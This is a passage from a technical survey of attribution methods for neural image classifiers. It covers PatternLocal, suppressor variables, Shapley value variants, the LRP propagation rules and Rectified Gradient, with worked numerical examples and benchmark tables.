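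### PatternLocal: a pattern for each prediction

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to keep the pattern idea but fit it separately around each input. Their method, PatternLocal, does not use the network's layers at all. It first obtains a local linear approximation of the model with weights w, for example from LIME. It then takes training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes the approximation's output ỹ = wᵀx for each. The attribution is

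a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var(ỹ) + λ)

where both statistics use the weighted examples and λ is a small constant that stabilises the result. Apart from λ and the weighting, this is the linear pattern again. Using ỹ and not the true label matters, because the true label would explain the task whatever the model had learned.

A three-variable example shows the intended effect. Two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d produce the features

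x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The third feature is a suppressor variable. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so at a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1 the weights are (−1, 2, 3). The suppressor variable gets the largest. Its covariance with the local output, however, is var(d)·(w₁ − w₂ + w₃), and −1 − 2 + 3 = 0. The pattern is therefore proportional to (−1, 2, 0).

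This derivation uses covariances over the entire dataset, which remain valid only if the neighbourhood around the input is very wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, all the features vary about equally and independently, so the pattern returns to the original weights, including the suppressor variable's. Between these extremes, the correction is partial. For example, if all three sources have variance 1 and the weighting is a Gaussian of width 1, the pattern at the same point is proportional to (−0.25, 0.75, 0.5). More local explanations therefore remove suppressor variables less completely.

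Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal against LIME, gradient methods and edge filters on three of the block-figure tasks. It clearly outperformed the other methods in the two non-linear tasks, except that edge filters were as good or better for moving figures on smoothed backgrounds. They also held the signal strength constant and replaced independent noise with correlated noise step by step. PatternLocal stayed stable while every other method got worse, which is the most direct evidence that it reduces the effect of suppressor variables.

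The comparison favoured PatternLocal in one respect. The researchers tuned each method's settings on a validation set to bring its maps as close as possible to the known answer, which isn't available outside a benchmark. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, including the width of the neighbourhood, while the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation had none.

Results on brain scans were weaker. The scans contained artificial lesions, and the network had to tell regular lesion shapes from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, because there were too few scans to fit single pixels. Lower is better for both measures in the table. Distance is the effort needed to move the map's importance onto the lesions, and misplaced importance is the fraction of importance outside them.

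| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Misplaced importance, only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients, and even the edge filter, over the whole map. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the thresholded comparison is more realistic, since readers look mainly at the brightest regions. PatternLocal had the smallest distance in that comparison, but 83 per cent of the remaining importance fell outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients placed less importance outside them on average, although its results varied enormously between scans. The paper's summary that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods therefore holds for most of the block-figure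 tasks but not for the scans.

PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each input, and it assumes that the same position means roughly the same thing in different images. This assumption is reasonable for aligned brain scans, but Gjølbye and colleagues warn that it may fail for natural photographs, so the difficulty with moving objects remains.

### Should a suppressor variable count as important?

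All these methods are based on the assumption that a feature should receive a non-zero attribution only if it is associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* formalizes this requirement as the statistical association property. Gradient×input, LRP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all violate it.

The argument for the requirement is that people can misread attribution maps. Wilming and colleagues describe a blood marker that reveals a disease but whose normal level differs between men and women. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex influences its output even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees sex marked as important may conclude that it is a risk factor, or may reject a sound model because it uses sex. A researcher looking for causes of the disease would also be misled.

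The argument against removing these signals is that the model does use the suppressor variable. In the two-pixel example, setting x₂ to 0 while leaving x₁ at 3 changes the output from 1 to 3. An engineer who removed the second pixel because its attribution was zero would ruin the predictions, and a fault in that pixel's sensor would do the same. The map (3, −2) is more useful to that engineer than (1, 0).

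Defenders of the association requirement reply that this experiment changes one pixel in a way that never happens in the data. Across the data, the output is statistically independent of x₂, so *Explainable AI needs formalization* questions what it means for a model to "use" such a feature.

A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, which measure how much a prediction changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The result depends on how the unknown features are filled in. The interventional version fills them in independently of the known features, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given the known ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, one group of researchers recommends the interventional version for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Another group prefers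 the conditional version for risk management because the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur.

Conditional Shapley values also give credit to suppressor variables, so they do not settle the argument over them. Suppose y and ε in the two-pixel example are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional values are (3, −2), the same as gradient×input. For the conditional values, knowing x₂ = 2 first leaves the expected output at 0, and adding x₁ = 3 then brings it to 1. In the other order, x₁ brings it to 1.5 and x₂ then lowers it to 1. Averaging each pixel's contribution over the two orders gives (1.25, −0.25). The suppressor variable on its own gives no information about the target, but it improves the estimate once x₁ is known. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become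 associated once their common effect is known. Here the target and the distractor are the causes, and x₁ is their common effect.

The same point exposes a weakness in the association requirement. In PatternLocal's three-variable example, the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with the class, because each is equally likely to be positive or negative in both classes. Under a strict feature-by-feature requirement, no feature would count as important, even though the model solves the problem perfectly. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a clear division may be impossible in non-linear problems. The XAI-TRIS benchmark avoids the difficulty by also counting features that determine the class by construction, which is possible only when the researcher has built the data.

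Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is stated. Each row below contains a different question about the second pixel, and each answer is correct.

| Question about x₂ | Answer in the two-pixel example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if this pixel changes and the other stays fixed? | Yes, from 1 to 3 when x₂ becomes 0 | Gradient×input or single-pixel deletion |
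| Does the output change if the distractor disappears from the scene? | No, it stays at 1 | Removing the whole disturbance from the input |
| Is this pixel associated with the target by itself? | No | Pattern methods, or a direct test on the data |
| Does this pixel add information once the other is known? | Yes, it moves the estimate from 1.5 to 1 | Conditional Shapley values |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) came to a similar conclusion about Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They compared the conditional and interventional versions on a credit risk model and a biological discovery problem, and each version worked better on one of them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the conditional version requires another model of how the features depend on one another, while the interventional version queries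 the network on inputs unlike its training data. The conditional version can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. This is a fault when debugging the model, but it can help reveal a proxy, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race in lending decisions.

Deletion tests cannot settle which side is right, because their scoring already favours one side. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* proves for a two-feature classifier that deleting a suppressor variable increases the error whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. A deletion test therefore rewards methods that mark suppressor variables, while a benchmark based on association penalises them for it. The deletion score is informative only if the question is whether the classifier relies on a feature, and the association score only if the question is whether the feature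 is associated with the target.

Some decisions need both kinds of answer. A hiring model may depend on a protected attribute because the attribute predicts the target, or because the model subtracts the attribute's influence from other features, which can make the output less dependent on it. Similarly, Clark and colleagues point out in the 2026 watermark study that a watermark can serve purely as a suppressor variable. In that case, its high attribution would not indicate a shortcut, and the model would not necessarily perform worse on images without it. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that a conventional method marks and that are also associated with the target. In the two-pixel example, this removes the second pixel, but the first keeps its attribution of 3, of which only 1 comes from the signal.

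## Choosing relevance propagation rules that damp noise

Pattern methods need training data to estimate the signal. It is simpler to change only the formula LRP uses to distribute each neuron's relevance, which requires only the trained network and the image. The changed rules shrink the large scores of opposite sign that a cancelled distractor leaves in a map, but they cannot identify which inputs contain the distractor.

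### Why the basic rule amplifies noise

Suppose three inputs contribute 4, −3 and 0.1 to a neuron's weighted sum, and the neuron's relevance equals that sum, 1.1. Under the basic rule, the inputs receive relevances of 4, −3 and 0.1. These still total 1.1, but their absolute values add up to 7.1. The next layer down can amplify these scores again, and large positive and negative values end up side by side in the map. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) links the overly complex maps of deep networks to gradient shattering, in which gradients become noisier as depth increases.

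Near-cancellation also makes the map unstable. If a ReLU neuron receives contributions of 4 and −3.99, their sum is 0.01. If the network's score rises one for one with the neuron's output, the neuron's relevance is also 0.01, and its inputs receive 4 and −3.99. When the second contribution falls to −4.01, the ReLU switches off and both inputs receive zero. The score has changed by only 0.01, but each input's entry in the map has changed by about 4. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that the size of such a jump depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, not on how much the image changed.

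They also measured the effect on VGG-16 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed the winning position in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The basic rule's relevance maps changed by 1.5 per cent, while those of three less noisy rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent. The maps still change somewhat under any of these rules, because the new winning position in a max-pooling window receives all the relevance that the old one had.

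### The ε, γ, αβ and z+ rules

Let zᵢ = xᵢwᵢ be the contribution of input i, z the sum of all contributions and R the neuron's relevance. Let zᵢ⁺ equal zᵢ where the contribution is positive and zero elsewhere, and let zᵢ⁻ do the same for negative contributions. The four rules are:

- **ε rule:** Rᵢ = zᵢ / (z + ε·sign(z)) · R
- **γ rule:** Rᵢ = (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖ + γzₖ⁺) · R
- **αβ rule:** Rᵢ = (α·zᵢ⁺/Σₖzₖ⁺ + β·zᵢ⁻/Σₖzₖ⁻) · R, with α + β = 1
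- **z+ rule:** Rᵢ = zᵢ⁺/Σₖzₖ⁺ · R, which is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) applies γ to the positive weights instead of the positive contributions. The two versions are equivalent when no input is negative, as after a ReLU.

For the neuron with contributions of 4, −3 and 0.1, the rules give:

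| Rule | Relevance of the three inputs | Total | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4, −3, 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| ε = 0.5 | 2.75, −2.06, 0.07 | 0.76 | 4.88 |
| γ = 1 | 1.69, −0.63, 0.04 | 1.1 | 2.37 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 2.15, −1.10, 0.05 | 1.1 | 3.30 |
| z+ | 1.07, 0, 0.03 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

The ε rule discards relevance without favouring either sign. It raises the denominator from 1.1 to 1.6, which shrinks all three scores by 31 per cent and absorbs 0.34 of the relevance. The loss grows as the contributions come closer to cancelling. The same ε would remove 5 per cent at a sum of 10 and 98 per cent at a sum of 0.01. A very small ε changes little, so the maps stay close to gradient×input.

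The γ rule discards part of the negative evidence. With γ = 1, it counts every positive contribution twice, so the second input's score falls from three quarters to three eighths of the first's. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, and increasing it without limit gives the z+ rule, which discards all negative evidence.

The αβ rule ignores the relative sizes of the total positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = −1, the negative inputs together always receive minus the neuron's relevance, however weak they are. For example, if a neuron with relevance 4.09 has contributions of 4.1 and −0.01, its inputs receive 8.18 and −4.09. The rule also fails to conserve relevance when a neuron's contributions all have the same sign. Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 and a relevance of 12. The usual implementation passes down 12, 6 and 6, twice the correct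 total. Their corrected version uses only the sign that is present and passes down 6, 3 and 3.

None of these rules identifies the distractor. If the −3 in the worked neuron cancels a distractor that also adds 3 to the first input, the signal's contributions are 1, 0 and 0.1, and the z+ rule comes close with 1.07, 0 and 0.03. But if glare contributes 2 and −2 through the first two inputs and the object contributes 0.5 through the third, the correct answer is 0, 0 and 0.5, and the z+ rule gives 0.4, 0 and 0.1. The resulting map has no negative speckle, but 80 per cent of its relevance is on the glare.

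### Different rules for different layers

Early uses of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the mixed assignment that later became common for image classifiers:

- **Late layers:** the ε rule with a small ε, or the basic rule, in the fully connected layers near the output.
- **Middle layers:** the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, usually with α = 1 or α = 2. The γ rule is a common alternative.
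- **Early layers:** the flat rule in the first layer, and sometimes in the next few. It divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, ignoring both weights and pixel values.

The late layers need a rule that keeps both positive and negative contributions because these layers separate the classes. A feature that counts for "cat" and against "dog" has a negative weight in the "dog" score, and the z+ rule would ignore that weight. The z+ rule can also reverse the meaning of a map when the explained score is negative. If two inputs contribute 1 and −2 to a score of −1, it assigns the whole −1 to the first input, the only one that supports the class. The basic rule correctly assigns 1 and −2.

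Damping matters more in the middle layers, where noise builds up over many steps. In the first layer, unlike rules that multiply by pixel values, the flat rule lets a black pixel receive relevance, and its shares do not depend on where the pixel scale has its zero. However, the flat rule loses detail because each neuron spreads its relevance evenly over the area it receives input from. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that extending the rule to all convolutional layers turned the map into a coarse patch, much like the output of Class Activation Mapping, which enlarges a low-resolution map from a late layer. The rule is unsuitable for fully connected layers because it would spread relevance evenly over every input.

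They illustrated the assignment with a photograph of a cat and a dog. When they used the basic rule, the z+ rule, Guided Backpropagation or PatternAttribution throughout VGG-16, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted the same areas. The mixed assignments highlighted the correct animal for each class.

For a quantitative test, the researchers measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object. They used 50,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and about 10,000 labelled photographs from Pascal VOC with a second network. This measure is meaningful only if the networks rely on the objects, so they first covered either the object or its surroundings with average colours, and found that covering the object lowered the class score more. They conclude that mixed rules improve both localisation and class sensitivity. This is good evidence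 for this assignment of rules, but localisation is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The test cannot show whether a map marks the right part of an object, and it penalises a map that correctly shows reliance on the background.

Gibaru and Nyiri tested VGG-16 with a single rule applied throughout the network. To measure faithfulness, they blurred image patches in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and took the gap between the two resulting class-score curves. A larger gap is better. Localisation is the share of absolute relevance that falls on the animal in pet photographs. The last column gives the rank correlation between the maps of absolute relevance for the network's top two classes.

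| Rule in every layer | Score absorbed by biases | Faithfulness | Localisation | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z+ | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Corrected αβ, α = 2 | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The basic rule scores low on faithfulness partly because its pixel scores alternate in sign and largely cancel when the test adds them up within a patch. The z+ and αβ rules avoid this cancellation, but they rank the pixels almost identically for both classes because applying them repeatedly pushes the maps towards one pattern. Keeping negative contributions with α = 2 does not prevent this, which supports using the basic or ε rule near the output.

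### Merging batch normalisation first

Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each neuron's weighted sum. This complicates LRP because the results of most rules depend on how a network's computation is divided into layers. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −3 to a sum of 1, and batch normalisation then adds 2. The output and its relevance are both 3. If we apply the z+ rule to the normalisation first, the shift receives 2 and the sum receives 1, which all goes to the first input. If we treat both steps as one layer with a bias of 2, the positive contributions are 4 from the first input and 2 from the bias, so the first input receives 2, twice as much as before, even though the function and the rule are the same.

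Merging the normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer, which Pahde and colleagues call canonization, removes this ambiguity. During training, the normalisation depends on the current batch of images, but in the finished network its statistics are fixed. It computes g(z − m) + d, where m is the stored mean, d a learned shift and g a learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation. If the preceding layer has weights w and bias b, a single layer with the following values gives the same output:

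w′ = g·w and b′ = g·(b − m) + d

This works directly for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, where the normalisation follows a convolution. When the normalisation comes before a convolution, the merged weights are just as easy to compute, but the bias can vary across the image. The padding zeros are added after normalisation and so don't receive its shift, which makes the correct bias near the edge different from the bias in the middle.

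DenseNet is harder because each block receives the outputs of several earlier blocks, and a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues move the normalisation after the ReLU, which they replace with a function whose threshold is t = m − d/g, the value that normalisation maps to zero. The new function keeps its input wherever the normalised value would be positive and outputs t elsewhere. Normalising afterwards gives exactly the original result, and the next convolution can then absorb the normalisation.

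They tested the procedure on four image classifiers and on a network that answers questions about pictures. They measured the maps' faithfulness, localisation, robustness to small changes, simplicity and response to a change of class. Merging generally helped for all the architectures, but the effect varied with the measure. A reader comparing two published LRP maps therefore needs to know whether both came from merged networks. Plain gradients and gradient×input avoid this issue because they depend only on the function the network computes.

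### Relative rules and small denominators

Nam and colleagues introduced Relative Attributing Propagation in 2019 to separate relevant from irrelevant neurons by comparing their influence. A negative score in its maps therefore means that an input was relatively unimportant, not necessarily that it was evidence against the class.

Relative LRP, which Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) propose in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, addresses a different problem, the division by small sums. To demonstrate it, they trained a small network on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. The network classified 91 per cent of the validation images correctly, but the basic rule's highest-scoring pixels matched the digits poorly. Their replacement is:

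Rᵢ = (|J|/N) · Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ / Mⱼ

Here Mⱼ is the number of inputs to neuron j, N is the number of neurons in the upper layer, and J is the set of those connected to input i. The rule divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of their contributions, so a neuron with a tiny output can no longer pass down large scores. For the contributions 4 and −3.99 with a relevance of 0.01, it gives about 0.02 and −0.02. The inputs of the neuron in the worked example receive 1.47, −1.10 and 0.04, in the same proportions as under the basic rule. The rule has no parameters to tune, but division by small values remains at ResNet's skip connections, where a block adds its input to its output.

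The main drawback is that relevance no longer adds up to the score, even approximately. Nyiri and Gibaru describe conservation as holding up to a multiplicative factor, so the maps show only relative importance. The relative scores can also depend on details that don't affect the network's output. If we double a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. Relative LRP doubles the relevance that reaches the inputs through that neuron, whereas the basic, γ, αβ and z+ rules give the same map as before. Nyiri and Gibaru's 2026 paper returns to exact conservation.

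### Limits on relevance and the tuning of γ

The damping rules also limit how large relevance can grow. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove bounds assuming merged batch normalisation and a starting relevance of 1. Under the αβ rule with α greater than 1, after t layers the positive scores sum to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹αᵗ, and the negative scores to no less than −2ᵗ⁻¹(α − 1)αᵗ⁻¹. Under the z+ rule, every score lies between 0 and 1. These bounds do not depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient depends on the product of all the layers' weight norms.

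For α = 2, the bound is far too loose to be useful in a deep network, because after 16 layers it allows positive scores of more than two billion times the starting relevance. In practice the growth can be much smaller. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the corrected αβ rule with α = 2 increased the total absolute relevance to 21 times the score in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022.

The bound for the γ rule requires γ to be greater than 1 and large enough for the network. If P is the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the total size of its negative ones, the condition is

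N < √γ · P

The denominator of the γ rule is (1 + γ)P − N. In an active ReLU neuron, P is larger than N if the bias counts as an input, so the denominator is safely positive. But smoother activation functions such as GELU let some negative sums through, so N can be larger than P. With P = 1 and N = 10, setting γ to 9 makes the denominator exactly zero, even though the rule is meant to prevent near-cancellation. The condition requires a γ above 100 for this neuron. Leaving out a large positive bias can cause the same problem in a ReLU network.

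Binder and colleagues apply the bounds to averages of maps over altered copies of an image. The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies for every method, but the bound on it also depends on the range of possible scores. That range is 1 for the z+ rule, while the average score in an image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 0.00002. It would take more than four billion copies to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that the error for one pixel is no larger than that average score, so the practical case for the rules rests on the experiments.

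Binder and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they averaged the maps of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, repeated this with new copies and measured the difference between the two averages. In the supplement to the version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, the median difference for the squared gradient is between 434 and about 250,000 times that for the z+ rule. Most of this gap reflects the scale of the scores. After the researchers scaled the averages to the same length, the ratio fell to between 1.1 and 4.2.

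The supplement also reports an automatically tuned version of the γ rule, called lifted γ. The table compares it with a fixed γ, using averages of 25 maps scaled to the same length and a nominal γ of 1,000 for both. Each figure is the squared gradient's median difference divided by the γ rule's, so values above 1 mean the γ rule is more stable.

| Network | Noise, fixed γ | Noise, lifted γ | Colour changes, fixed γ | Colour changes, lifted γ |
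|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

With a fixed γ, the maps were less stable than the squared gradient in five of the six comparisons. Tuning γ made them more stable than the squared gradient, although on EfficientNet this advantage disappeared with 100 copies. The 2025 preprint had reported much better results for a fixed γ. For unscaled averages on EfficientNet with noise, it gave a ratio of 2,217.5, while the 2026 supplement gives 0.9. Given the later figures, a fixed γ is hard to recommend without checking it on the particular network.

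A stable map is useful only if it is also faithful. In deletion tests on the same three networks, faithfulness fell when γ was too low or when the αβ rule gave too much weight to negative contributions. For Swin, the supplement treats a fixed γ of 10 as too low and 1,000 as appropriate, so a value that works on one network may fail on another. Pahde and colleagues instead search for good settings by scoring the resulting maps on different measures. These partly conflict, so the best γ depends on which measures the user chooses.

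### The rules as optimal transport

Choosing among these rules would be easier if they followed from a common principle. Gibaru and Nyiri derive the basic, z+ and αβ rules from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one distribution to another under constraints. They treat relevance as a flow through the network that must be conserved at every hidden neuron, like electric current at a junction. Each rule supplies a reference, the proportions in which a neuron should divide its relevance. For the neuron in the worked example, the reference is (4, −3, 0.1) under the basic rule and (4, 0, 0.1) under the z+ rule.

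The next step is to find the conserved flow that differs least from the reference, as measured by relative entropy, which is zero when the proportions match exactly. According to the theorem, exactly one conserved flow reaches zero, and the LRP rule produces it. The γ rule also fits this framework, with zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺ as its reference. The ε rule does not fit because it absorbs relevance, which violates conservation.

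The theorem puts the rules in a common form but does not determine which one to use. Any reference whose entries do not sum to zero at a neuron gives an optimal flow, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that optimality does not guarantee faithfulness. In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) offer another common framework, in which gradients and the αβ rules correspond to different equilibria of a two-player game on the network.

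The transport account also leads to a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the flow with the reference over the whole network instead of neuron by neuron. In a small example with two paths, the contributions in the lower layer are equal, while those in the upper layer are 4 and 1. LRP sends 4 of the 5 units of relevance along the first path because it uses only the upper layer at that point. The Sinkhorn rule uses both layers and sends 3.33. On VGG-16, the Sinkhorn rule was less faithful than the z+ rule, scoring 0.329 compared with 0.431, and each map took 22 seconds instead of 0.16. A modified version reached 0.427 but took 93 seconds.

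A rule chosen for VGG-16 may not suit ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose GELU activations and skip connections allow negative hidden values. The standard z+ rule lost 45 per cent of the score where both inputs to a skip connection's sum were negative. The corrected version conserved the score, but its faithfulness was only 0.216, the same as the basic rule's. Gradient×input no longer equals the basic rule in this network, so its faithfulness was different, at 0.063.

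The highest faithfulness, 0.249, came from a variant of the αβ rule that sets each neuron's α to the neuron's value divided by the largest value in its layer. When α lies between 0 and 1, β is positive, so inputs that lowered the neuron's value receive positive relevance. With α = 0.5, the inputs in the worked example would receive 0.54, 0.55 and 0.01, with the largest score going to the input that contributed −3. Such a map may show where the network is sensitive, but a positive score no longer means that the input is evidence for the class.

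## Thresholding and clipping relevance at each layer

LRP rules change how a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs. Filtering the backward pass is a blunter way to remove noise, in which each layer passes on only part of what it receives. Rectified Gradient blocks weak and negative contributions. Amplitude filters instead suppress the largest values. A third method learns a separate filter for every image.

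### Irrelevant features that survive the forward pass

A ReLU lets any positive sum through, whether or not it matters for the class. In the backward pass, the gradient travels through the same ReLU to the pixels that produced the sum. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, propose this as the cause of noisy gradient maps. The attribution method therefore has to remove irrelevant features during the backward pass, because the network does not filter them out in the forward pass.

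To test the idea, they covered the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the same patch of random pixels. The network trained on these images was 73.1 per cent accurate, close to the 74.6 per cent of a network trained on the originals. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the gradient there was not zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the patch never varied and so training gave the network no reason to become insensitive to it. The gradient may correctly show how the network would react to a change in the patch.

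The researchers also deleted features inside a network, using 100 images in which they had outlined the object. Deleting object features reduced the class's lead over the next-highest class more than deleting background features did. Even so, the network seemed to retain both kinds of feature about equally, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers judged this by eye and left a proper count to later work.

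### The Rectified Gradient rule

Let a be a neuron's activation and g the value that reaches it from the layer above. An ordinary backward pass sends g through the ReLU wherever a is positive. Rectified Gradient uses a stricter condition:

pass g if a·g > τ, otherwise pass 0

The product a·g estimates the neuron's contribution to the score. Without filtering, it equals the neuron's relevance under the basic LRP rule. At the input, the method multiplies the remaining values by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

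Kim and colleagues used a small example to reject three other conditions. In it, four neurons have activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the score's gradients with respect to them are 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. Only one neuron may pass its value down.

| Quantity compared with the threshold | Neuron selected | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, a | First | 3 |
| Gradient, g | Fourth | 0 |
| Size of the contribution, ignoring its sign | Third | −100 |
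| Contribution, a·g | Second | 20 |

Selecting by activation alone doesn't account for how much the score depends on the neuron, and selecting by gradient alone can pick an inactive neuron. Ignoring the sign selects the neuron with the largest effect, but that neuron counts against the class. In the researchers' sample images, using the signed condition at the output and the unsigned one below it often highlighted the background or missed the features that identify the object.

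A drawback of the signed condition is that the map would show only the 20 in favour, even though the four contributions in the example add up to −77.

### Setting the percentile

A fixed τ could block everything before it reached the pixels, so the method sets τ to a chosen percentile of the contributions in each layer. Kim and colleagues varied this percentile on Inception V4, an image classifier. For photographs of butterflies, the maps barely changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles. The researchers suggest this is because a ReLU sets most activations to zero, so the threshold is also zero. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the maps showed the butterfly together with nearby flowers or grass. Above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings.

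The main comparisons used the 98th percentile. A flower missing from the attribution at that setting may still have affected the network's output, since it would have appeared at a lower percentile. The method has no criterion for choosing the correct percentile.

Zero padding can cause large activations along the border, which can pass the threshold in place of real features. The researchers therefore set the border of the gradient to zero before each padded convolution, though this could make evidence near the edge fainter. They also sometimes divided the gradient at max-pooling layers in proportion to the activations, which smooths the rough maps that thresholding produces.

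### Guided Backpropagation as a special case

When τ is zero, a neuron passes its value down only if a·g is positive. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a and g must both be positive, which is also the condition in Guided Backpropagation. Rectified Gradient with τ = 0 therefore gives the same map as Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative scores removed. With this setting, the first two neurons in the example above would pass their values down. Adding a tiny constant to every activation gives DeconvNet, in which the fourth neuron would too.

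This relationship raises a concern because Nie and colleagues had shown that Guided Backpropagation can reproduce the input image even in an untrained network. Kim and colleagues replied that their rule does not meet the assumptions of that proof, since its threshold varies between layers and the product a·g is not normally distributed.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) weaken this defence in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation, Rectified Gradient and the z+ rule all approximately reproduce the input. The weights only need to have no preferred direction. Much as in Nie and colleagues' analysis, this happens because the weights of the active neurons add up to something that resembles the image.

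The proof assumes random weights, so it does not rule out class information in a trained network's maps. For deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues argue that each filter removes negative contributions, which pulls the map further towards the input. This always holds when τ is zero. A higher threshold also removes small positive contributions, so for Rectified Gradient it holds only if the removed negative contributions are larger in total than the removed positive ones. Sarpong and Commey also cite experimental support for the concern about Guided Backpropagation, from a test in which replacing the trained weights with random ones left its maps visually similar.

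### Tests of Rectified Gradient

Kim and colleagues tested whether thresholding the finished map would work as well as filtering at every layer. They removed the lowest 95 per cent of scores from the other methods' maps, but this did not remove the background noise. Maps from intermediate layers suggested that the noise remained because small gradients in the background grew through repeated multiplication, and some were as large as those on the object by the time they reached the pixels.

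In the test with the random patch, Rectified Gradient with smoothed pooling assigned the patch the least attribution, and DeepLIFT assigned it a similarly small amount. Rectified Gradient also assigned less attribution to the background than the other methods did.

The most informative test involved retraining the network after replacing pixels with a constant value. One version replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest, which should reduce accuracy, and the other replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, which should leave accuracy high. The table summarises the results over five fractions of replaced pixels, with three networks for each fraction. Lower is better in both columns.

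| Method | Accuracy after replacing the highest-ranked pixels | Shortfall in accuracy after replacing the lowest-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |
| Gradient×input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| Random order | 0.556 | 0.444 |

Rectified Gradient was clearly better at finding pixels that were not needed for the task. Its lead in finding the most important pixels was only 0.002, too small to be strong evidence of a difference with three networks per setting.

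To test class sensitivity, the researchers changed images imperceptibly so that the network predicted another class, then compared the maps from before and after the change. In some examples, only the Rectified Gradient maps changed to match the new prediction. In others, no method's map changed much. This evidence is indirect because the test altered the image instead of comparing maps for two classes on the same image.

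Like gradient×input, Rectified Gradient ends by multiplying by the input, so any pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero, even if the network relies on it. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, added a black square to half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect it. The network was 99.8 per cent accurate, yet Rectified Gradient gave every pixel in the square a score of zero. Rescaling the pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5 moves the problem to mid-grey pixels, including parts of grey owls. Leaving out the final multiplication but keeping the filter at each layer made the square visible.

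### Amplitude filters in a stroke-imaging study

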